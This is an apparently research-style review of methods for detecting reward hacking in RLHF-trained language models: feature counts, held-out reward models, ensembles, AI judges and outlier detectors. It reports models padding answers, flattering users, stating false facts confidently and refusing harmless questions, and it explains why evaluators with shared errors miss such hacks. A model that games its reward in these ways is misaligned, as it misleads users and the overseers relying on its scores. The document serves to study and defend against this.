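No published study appears to have measured how often a perplexity or diversity alarm catches real reward hacking and how often it goes off in healthy runs. Researchers have evaluated other detectors more directly. *RH-Detect* (2026) measures false alarms from AI judges, *EvilGenie* (2025) checks held-out tests and AI judges against human review on coding tasks, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests a detector of outliers inside a reward model.

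The evidence for perplexity and entropy comes mostly from failing runs, where their curves changed at about the same time as quality. Estimating a false-alarm rate requires healthy runs as well. Shi and colleagues could come closest to an estimate, because they trained with many settings and tracked the win rate throughout. They report that entropy and the win rate often reversed direction together, but not how many entropy reversals occurred without a decline in quality or how many declines occurred without an entropy reversal.

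The Olmo results suggest that a single limit on diversity loss would work badly. Embedding spread fell by about 37% in Instruct and 11% in Think, relative to the start of DPO. A 20% limit would flag Instruct and pass Think, although neither drop is evidence of reward hacking. A policy that had learned to flatter its users might lose less diversity than either model.

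## Can length, format and recurring phrases reveal it?

Perplexity and entropy can show that a policy's answers have changed without showing how. Counts of specific features, such as the words per answer or the share of answers with a bulleted list, are easy to compute and interpret. They can also reveal fluent hacks that barely affect perplexity. But someone has to choose the feature first, and a count alone doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

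### What to count

| Feature | Simple measurement | Harmless reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens or characters per answer | Questions that need more detail |
| Format | Share of answers with lists, headings, tables or bold text | More requests for instructions |
| Hedges | Rate of phrases such as "it depends" or "I'm not certain" | Better awareness of what the model doesn't know |
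| Praise | Rate of phrases such as "great question" | More prompts that ask for feedback |
| Refusals | Share of answers that decline the request | More harmful requests |
| Words | Mentions of each word per 10,000 answers | A change of topic |

Text-search patterns are enough to detect most of these, but they miss behaviour that has no fixed wording. For example, counting praise phrases would catch only the most obvious part of the agreeableness in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because a model can endorse a bad plan without complimenting anyone.

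Developers can use preference data to choose which features to monitor. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) automatically extracted the features that distinguish paired answers in seven datasets, then estimated each feature's effect on the win rate, controlling for length. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusals lowered it by 31. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, but helping with violent or illegal requests also lowered it. Whether training increases or decreases a feature therefore depends on the data. These effects are correlations, but a reward model can learn them even if the features didn't cause the raters' choices.

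### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Researchers have studied length the most. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets: general questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). They sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared the proxy reward before and after training within each band. They then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers, to get the reward gain at matched length.

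Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. AI annotators then compared policies trained with the reward model and policies trained with the formula against the starting model.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at matched length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
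|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain came from other changes.

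The length-only results do not mean that the annotators simply preferred longer text. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of 48% with an average of 141 tokens. The policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

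Later reward models still favour length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, found length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards sycophancy and overconfidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods for removing length bias, and the best still left a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length.

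The extra length is often unnecessary. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training with GRPO doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. A method that takes length into account raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

### Telling useful length from padding

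Longer answers may really be better, so a small gain at matched length does not prove that the extra text is padding. To find out, a developer has to compare the quality of policy and reference answers of similar length, using careful raters or another held-out evaluator instead of the proxy reward. The reference model tends to write long answers when there is more to say. A policy that pads reaches the same length with less content, so its long answers should be worse than the reference model's.

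In this invented example, raters score answers from 0 to 10.

| | Share of answers that are long | Quality of short answers | Quality of long answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Policy that adds useful detail | 80% | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Policy that pads | 80% | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

When each policy's answers are combined with the reference model's, half are short and half are long, so both length bands get equal weight. At matched length, the useful policy gains 0.2 points, only a quarter of its total gain of 0.8, even though its extra length is worth having. The padding policy loses 0.4 points at matched length, but its average quality is almost unchanged, which would hide the poor quality of its long answers.

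The comparison should use several answers from each model to the same prompts. Otherwise, it may pair the policy's long answers to easy questions with the reference model's long answers to hard ones. If the two models' answers hardly overlap in length, a developer can have an editor shorten the policy's answers without removing information, then check whether raters like the shortened versions less.

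*ODIN* (2024) applied the same idea to whole training runs. The researchers trained policies with many settings, plotted each one's score from an AI judge against its average answer length, and compared the curves formed by the best scores at each length. A better method raises the curve instead of just moving along it by producing longer answers.

Some benchmarks correct for length statistically. They model the probability that the policy's answer wins as

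$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\alpha + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer the policy's answer is than its opponent's. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero gives $\sigma(\alpha)$, the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose a policy's answers are always one standard deviation longer, it wins 70% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. Its length-controlled win rate is then 56%.

According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), controlling for length raised the agreement between the AlpacaEval benchmark and LMArena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction gives no credit for length itself, so it also discounts useful detail. Developers should look at scores with and without the correction.

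Answer length can look normal, or even improve, while a model hacks the reward in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without one, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was unchanged. But the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions was 41%, compared with 56% without the penalty.

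Flattering answers can even be shorter than others. In the same work, the researchers examined eight models' answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a surface feature that grew over several model releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

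The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation broke down the counts by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response, compared with all other traffic, was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

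times as high. An overall average dilutes a change like this. If all segments start with the same rate, and the rate rises tenfold in a segment with 2.5% of the traffic, the overall rate rises by only 22.5%.

Measuring by segment also makes rare words easier to detect. Suppose "goblin" goes from 1 mention per 10,000 answers to 2.75, a 175% increase. An evaluation with 2,000 answers would average 0.2 mentions before the change and 0.55 after, so it would probably not reveal the increase. If Nerdy answers had 26.7 times the new average rate, as in OpenAI's data, 2,000 of them would contain about 15 mentions.

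Relative change is more informative than absolute change for a rare word. Here the absolute increase is less than 0.02 percentage points, which is too small to exceed any ordinary limit. But relative changes in small counts are noisy, so a developer should act on them only when the word has a minimum number of mentions.

OpenAI called a single use of the word "goblin" harmless or even charming. The word matters for detection because it was a visible sign of an error in the reward, and the same steps could trace a more harmful habit to its source.

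### Auditing the reward with and without the feature

A rising count does not show why the feature is spreading. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

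If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, about half of the datasets would show higher scores by chance. OpenAI does not state how many datasets it used. The smallest number consistent with 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing higher scores, and a fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. The percentage does not measure the size of the bonus, which determines how strongly training encourages the word.

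This audit leaves another explanation open. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in general, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A stricter audit edits one answer so that the two versions differ only in the feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the reward's bias towards a feature $A$ as

$$\text{bias}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\,y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

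This is the average change in reward from adding the feature to an otherwise similar answer. The researchers used three language models to make the edits, in case one model's edits changed more than the feature.

Across a broad mix of prompts, adding a list barely changed the reward from Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a public benchmark of reward models. The average change was 0.02 points. On requests for how-to guides, however, a list added 2.30 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead corresponds to a 91% chance of winning the comparison. An audit therefore needs to cover the kinds of prompt on which the list count changed.

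A preference for lists in a how-to guide may be reasonable. To separate good preferences from errors, the researchers asked an AI judge to compare the same pairs, and counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and the judge did not. Adding plausible false details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time. This check is weaker when evaluators share a bias, as when every reward model in an ensemble favours the same formulaic answers.

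The audit and the count are more useful together, because a reward model can favour a feature that the policy never learns to produce, and a feature can become more common for reasons unrelated to the reward. If the count rises and the audit shows that the reward model favours the feature, the developer has a likely cause and can test it by changing the reward.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

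OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But it found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt, and concluded that the habit had transferred.

Training on model outputs can reinforce such a habit. The reward favours a playful style, some rewarded answers mention creatures, and the policy starts to mention creatures more often. If developers then include these answers in supervised fine-tuning data, the next model learns the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

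Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of spread by training models to show four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state before training. Habits tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt moved the activations further, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The habit in OpenAI's model still spread even though the Nerdy prompt was much less ordinary, so developers should measure features under prompts where training did not reward them as well as prompts where it did.

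### Finding features nobody thought to count

OpenAI's first check included "goblin" only because one researcher happened to notice it. Further investigation turned up the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The simplest remedy is to count every word and short phrase in two checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, then rank them by relative change. With a large enough sample, this would find an increase in mentions of goblins, but not a preference for longer lists. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark for features that predict which answer wins, and most of those it found were structural features that word and phrase counts cannot capture, such as length thresholds and numbers of list items.

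Language models can propose broader differences between models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the system grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. The method also found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

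A language model asked to find differences may report some that are not real. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this by proposing hypotheses from one set of prompts and testing them on another. A second language model scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote it. A statistical correction then limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. The researchers instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas, and the method identified the persona in every run. These personas were probably easier to detect than the small changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

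Even a correct list of differences can be too long to act on. When Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, they confirmed differences in about 108 of 135 groups of prompts. Many of these differences may not be reward hacking. Checking whether the reward favors each one can narrow the list to those that training encourages.

Reward biases involving rare features remain hard to detect. In tests by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, a language model was most likely to identify a planted bias when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many did not. Their search can reach some unusual features by modifying earlier guesses. After one sampled answer happened to contain a typo, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B often gave higher rewards to text with three spaces between words.

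A method that uses only outputs cannot find behaviour that the prompts do not elicit. Kempf and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned to assume its user was female, and their methods missed the assumption because few prompts gave the model a reason to express it. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore include prompts from every task and personality used in training, along with ordinary requests without a system prompt.

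## Can a second reward model or an AI judge reveal it?

Counting surface features works only when a person or a search procedure finds the right feature. A second evaluator avoids this problem because it scores the whole answer. If the policy exploits an error in the training reward model that a *held-out evaluator* (one whose scores are not used in training) does not make, the two scores will diverge. Experiments show this often happens. But evaluators also share many errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores.

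### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a simple version of this at Anthropic. They split their preference comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model (the train model) and used the other (the test model) only to score the results, like held-out test data. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and test models of all seven sizes scored each one.

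In every case, the two scores agreed closely at first, and then the test model's score fell below the other. In the main example, they agreed for about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

Bai and colleagues show the gap as two diverging curves. The two models' raw scores are not on a common scale, so it is better to compare the gain each gives the policy over the reference model on the same prompts. Suppose the train model scores the policy's answers 2.0 points above the reference model's, and the test model scores them 1.5 points above. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gains imply win rates of 88% and 82%. The policy has exploited some of the train model's errors but still looks much better than the reference model. If the train model's gain then rises to 2.5 while the test model's falls to 1.0, the win rates become 92% and 73%, and the fall in the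 test model's gain indicates overoptimisation.

The raters' careless choices differ between the two halves of the data, so the test model can expose reward that comes from fitting this noise. But the same raters labeled both halves, following the same instructions and comparing the same kinds of answers. Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment is not conclusive because both models may fail together.

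In one of their own test cases, a user asks how the US president is elected. In one answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their reward models strongly preferred the wrong explanation, so a policy that learned to make up plausible facts could have scored well with both the train and test models.

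### Reward models that agree until a policy exploits one

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when trained almost identically. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes.

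The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both tasks with human preference data.

Two reward models can choose different answers without either being wrong, since several of the 16 answers may be equally good. The scores of the chosen answers are more informative. Reward models with the same pretraining as the model that made the choice gave the answers it chose higher scores than models with different pretraining did. The models' rankings of the policy's answers also diverged during reinforcement learning, most of all with a weak KL penalty. Rankings differed more between models with different pretraining.

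A second copy of the training reward model, fine-tuned with a different seed, is therefore a poor held-out evaluator. It shares too many of the errors that the policy is likely to exploit.

Training both reward models on the same preference data causes a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on it. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which further training of the policy lowered its win rate.

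### Five hacks that an ensemble missed

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that if one model wrongly gives an answer a high score, the others will not. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five. When the system picked the best of many summaries, the average win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

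Even the more varied ensemble did not stop reward hacking. The researchers identified five changes in the policies' answers that all its members rewarded.

| Task | Change during training | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | More answers in list format | About 50% of answers, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Longer summaries | Length doubled |
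| Summaries of Reddit posts | More copying from the post | Longest matching sequence of characters doubled |
| Factual summaries of articles | Shorter summaries | Rapid fall |
| Factual summaries of articles | Fewer numbers | Rapid fall |

The figure for lists applies to the policy trained on the ensemble and to three of the five policies trained on single members. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so checking that data would not have revealed a bias towards lists. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both.

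Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree mainly about answers close to the boundary between good and bad. Far from the training data, the models may all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Simple counts would have revealed all five changes, so measuring surface features can catch hacks that similar evaluators all approve.

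### Why another study found that ensembles work

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion with less varied ensembles. Its five reward models differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The researchers tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, best-of-n selection caused no overoptimisation when it used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Plain averaging failed to prevent overoptimisation when they reversed 25% of the preference labels.

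With PPO, the ensembles also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' findings. Coste and colleagues used the same gold reward model to label the comparisons and to judge the results. If that model scores long answers higher, long answers count as good by definition. The experiment therefore leaves out any label bias that all five members would learn. The remaining errors are mostly ones that vary between members, which an ensemble can reduce.

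*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results mathematically. Suppose a developer averages $n$ reward models produced by the same random training process. As $n$ grows, the quality of the best policy for this average approaches that of the best policy for the process's mean reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models' individual errors cancel out, the result is as good as training on the true reward. If every model tends to overrate flattery, the mean reward overrates it too, and adding models only brings the policy closer to the optimum for that flawed reward.

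### What disagreement cannot show

It is tempting to use disagreement between evaluators as an alarm, since it requires no human labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. In a simple version of their model, evaluator $j$ gives an answer the score

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's target quality, $c$ is the error that all evaluators share, and $u_j$ is evaluator $j$'s own error. When a developer subtracts one evaluator's score from another's, both $q$ and $c$ cancel. Disagreement therefore depends only on the individual errors. Averaging the scores reduces these errors but leaves $c$ unchanged.

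Suppose three evaluators give an answer 6, 7 and 8 points. Its quality could be 7 with no shared error, or 4 with a shared error of +3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can determine which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. A developer can identify the shared error only with outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

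If the evaluators share an error, a policy that learns to trigger it will raise all their scores without increasing their disagreement. High disagreement is not a reliable sign of danger either, because it can come from independent errors that averaging the scores mostly removes.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Evaluators whose errors are correlated provide less information than their number suggests. If $J$ evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of $r$, their average is as accurate as that of

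$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

independent evaluators. For five judges and an error correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges of the same kind helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The next table applies Afrin and Shihab's formulas to five judges whose individual scores each have an error variance of 1.

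| Error correlation | Expected disagreement (variance) | Error variance of the average | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The panel with the least disagreement has the least reliable average. A developer who treated agreement as reassurance would trust the worst panel most.

Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. If a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers and the errors have light tails, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the error variance of the average. This excludes any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, since it does not affect the choice. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is 3.7 points for a single judge, 3.1 for five judges with an error correlation of 0.6, and 1.7 for five independent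 judges. Correlation this strong therefore removes most of the reduction that five independent judges would provide.

In an experiment with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. On school mathematics problems, a panel of five still selected correct answers more often than single judges did, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and overestimated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than a plain average.

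### Why one outside anchor is not enough

To measure the error that judges share, a developer needs an anchor, an outside estimate of quality such as a careful human rating or the result of a program that checks the answer. The developer subtracts the anchor from each judge's score and treats the difference as that judge's error.

But the anchor has errors too. If it underrates an answer by two points, every judge appears to overrate that answer by two points, as if the judges shared an error. Suppose the five judges in the table have an error correlation of 0.6, and the anchor has independent errors with a variance of 0.5. The error variance of the judges' average then appears to be 1.18 instead of 0.68, and the panel appears to be worth 1.3 judges instead of 1.5. Afrin and Shihab's estimate for real reward models used another learned model as the anchor, so it could be too pessimistic for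 this reason, or too optimistic if the anchor shares the judges' errors.

A second anchor can remove the distortion. Write $\bar s$ for the judges' average score and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two anchors. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar s-a_1,\; \bar s-a_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{error of } \bar s)$$

provided the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The covariance keeps only what the two differences have in common. Each anchor's error appears in just one of them, so it drops out, and the result in the example is 0.68 again.

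This works only if the anchors are independent, which is more plausible when they use different methods, such as a program that checks answers and a learned judge. Two similar language models may make the same mistakes, which the calculation then mixes into the result. Good anchors are also hard to find for open-ended writing. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When two anchors tend to rank answers in opposite orders, the conclusion depends on which one the developer chooses.

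Precise estimates also take a lot of data. The researchers tried to use the two-anchor method to guarantee a limit on the error for mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they calculated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### A reward for refusing to discuss yogurt

A held-out reward model can clearly expose a hack when it does not share the error the hack exploits. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained language models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness according to weights stated in the prompt. They then scored the models' answers again with reward models not used in training.

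When the weights strongly favoured harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out model gave them negative ones. The problem affected every training method in the comparison. It did not occur on another dataset, BeaverTails, where the requests were harmful and refusing was appropriate.

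The training reward model had learned harmlessness from Bai and colleagues' dataset. For the harmlessness data, they asked workers to choose the more harmful of two answers, so models could learn from the comparisons what to avoid but little about what a good reply looks like. They observed that declining to answer was probably enough for a very good score, and they had also seen policies recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. It mattered that the held-out model was different, because a test model fitted to the other half of the same data might well have rewarded the refusals too.

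The conflicting scores alone do not show which model is right. In this case, a developer can find out by reading a few answers, but might need an expert for a difficult medical question.

The same rescoring can also reveal that a training method depends too heavily on particular reward models. One method in the comparison, which fine-tunes a model on answers labelled with their reward values, performed far worse under the held-out reward models. Lee and colleagues' new method still outperformed the others.

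### Checking the proxy on the policy's current answers

A gap between average scores shows that two evaluators disagree about how much the policy has improved. A developer can also check whether the proxy reward still ranks the policy's current answers correctly by sampling two answers to each prompt from the latest checkpoint and counting how often the proxy and a held-out evaluator prefer the same one. The two scores do not have to be on the same scale because only the order matters.

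*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tracked this accuracy on a summarisation task, with a gold reward model as the held-out evaluator. Under standard training, the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50% as the KL divergence grew, so it ranked the policy's answers barely better than chance. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed.

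They also measured how this misdirects training. They used a variant of GRPO, which reinforces a poor answer if the proxy scores it above the average for its prompt. The share of answers that the proxy placed on the wrong side of the average grew during standard training. Ono and colleagues developed a method that gives less weight to answers whose side would change if the reward model were slightly different. It kept the proxy's accuracy at around 60%. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7% before training to 60.0% with their method and 21.0% with standard training.

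In practice, the held-out evaluator makes mistakes of its own, which compress the scale. If the proxy is right with probability $a$, the held-out evaluator is right with probability $b$, and their mistakes are independent, then

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If a held-out evaluator is right 80% of the time, a fall in the proxy's accuracy from 70% to 50% lowers their agreement only from 62% to 50%. With 1,000 prompts and one pair of answers each, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer would notice this fall but could miss a small one. Shared mistakes raise agreement, and two evaluators that make exactly the same mistakes agree 100% of the time.

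Agreement can also fall in a healthy run. As a policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike, they become harder to rank, even if the reward model has not become worse. The developer can allow for this by counting only pairs that the held-out evaluator separates by a clear margin.

Comparing answers within the same prompt is important. Two evaluators' scores can correlate highly across all prompts merely because both score answers to easy prompts higher. Afrin and Shihab cite Landesberg (2026), who found on 5,000 prompts that this overall correlation greatly exaggerated a judge's ability to pick the best of four answers.

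### Biases of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. It needs no preference data of its own, so it may avoid errors that come from the training comparisons, but it has known biases.

Some judges favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the policy's answer always comes first, a policy that has not improved appears to win 60% of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by presenting each pair to PaLM 2 in both orders, sampling eight judgements for each order and taking the majority verdict.

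Judges can also favour their own text or text from related models. Afrin and Shihab cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can recognise their own answers and prefer them even when people consider the alternatives equally good. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a judge's answers, then uses the same judge to compare that model with an unrelated one, should expect an inflated win rate.

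Other biases concern style, including the preferences for length and confidence that reward models also show. These can be more serious than position bias for detecting reward hacking. If the judge's preference for the first answer stays constant during training, it shifts every checkpoint's win rate by a similar amount and has little effect on the trend. But if the policy becomes more confident with each checkpoint, a preference for confident wording inflates the win rate by a growing amount, so the win rate shows steady progress that is partly or wholly false. Wahi's production case, in which answers adopted an AI judge's favoured vocabulary, shows how large this effect can be.

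Using several judges from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their errors tend to be correlated. According to Afrin and Shihab's review, Kim and colleagues (2025) found substantial correlations between the errors of more than 350 language models, including models from different developers. Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine leading models from seven families and found that their votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula for the effective number of judges, this corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.44.

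### Choosing a held-out evaluator

The evaluator should have different pretraining from the training reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found a benefit from changing only the pretraining seed, and models from different families usually differ in more ways than that. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so the developer should test the evaluator on known failures, such as padded, flattering or confidently wrong answers, each paired with a better answer that careful human raters chose. If the evaluator prefers the bad answers, it will not detect a policy that learns to write them.

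The second reward model should also be trained on preference data collected from different raters under different instructions. Open reward models with different names may have been trained on the same public datasets, so their documentation is worth checking. A program that can verify part of the task, such as a calculation or a quotation, is a useful additional evaluator because its mistakes are unlikely to resemble those of a learned model.

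Finally, training must never use the evaluator's scores, whether as a reward or to filter training data, tune settings or choose the final checkpoint. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by an evaluator's score is a mild form of best-of-n selection, and it favours checkpoints that the evaluator overrates. Ono and colleagues used their gold model to choose the settings for every training method. This treated the methods alike but made the gold model a less independent check on the results. A developer who selects checkpoints with a second evaluator needs a third to check the selected checkpoint.

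## Do detectors built specifically for reward hacking work better?

A second evaluator can miss a hack because it shares errors with the training reward model, so some researchers have built detectors that look for signs of hacking. In their developers' tests, these detectors often identify hacked answers better than the proxy reward or a simple count. But most of the tests involve familiar hacks, such as padding and needless refusals, so they give little evidence of how well the detectors would find a new one.

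In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early work on such detectors, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) treated detecting reward hacking as anomaly detection. They assumed that the developer has a trusted policy, and asked whether a detector could recognise a misbehaving policy by comparing its actions with the trusted one's. In preference fine-tuning, the natural trusted policy is the reference model. An anomaly detector doesn't need a list of hacks in advance, but it flags anything unusual, including the answers of a policy that has improved. KL divergence has the same weakness. A better detector needs a measure of distance that ignores harmless changes.

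### Outliers inside a reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* looks for such a measure inside a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from that vector. For each comparison, training maximises

$$\ln\sigma\big(r(s_w)-r(s_l)\big) - \lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

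The first term is the usual log-probability of the rater's choice. InfoRM represents each answer by a normal distribution over vectors, $p(s\mid x,y)$, and the second term penalizes any difference between this distribution and a standard one that is the same for every answer. Ignoring the answer completely would avoid the penalty, so the model keeps a feature only if it helps enough to predict raters' choices. The compression does little harm to accuracy. With Llama 2 7B, InfoRM picked the preferred answer in 73.7% of test comparisons about helpfulness, compared with 73.6% for an ordinary reward model.

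To detect hacking, the researchers pass the reference model's answers through InfoRM and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors. They then measure how far each of the policy's answers lies from that mean, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

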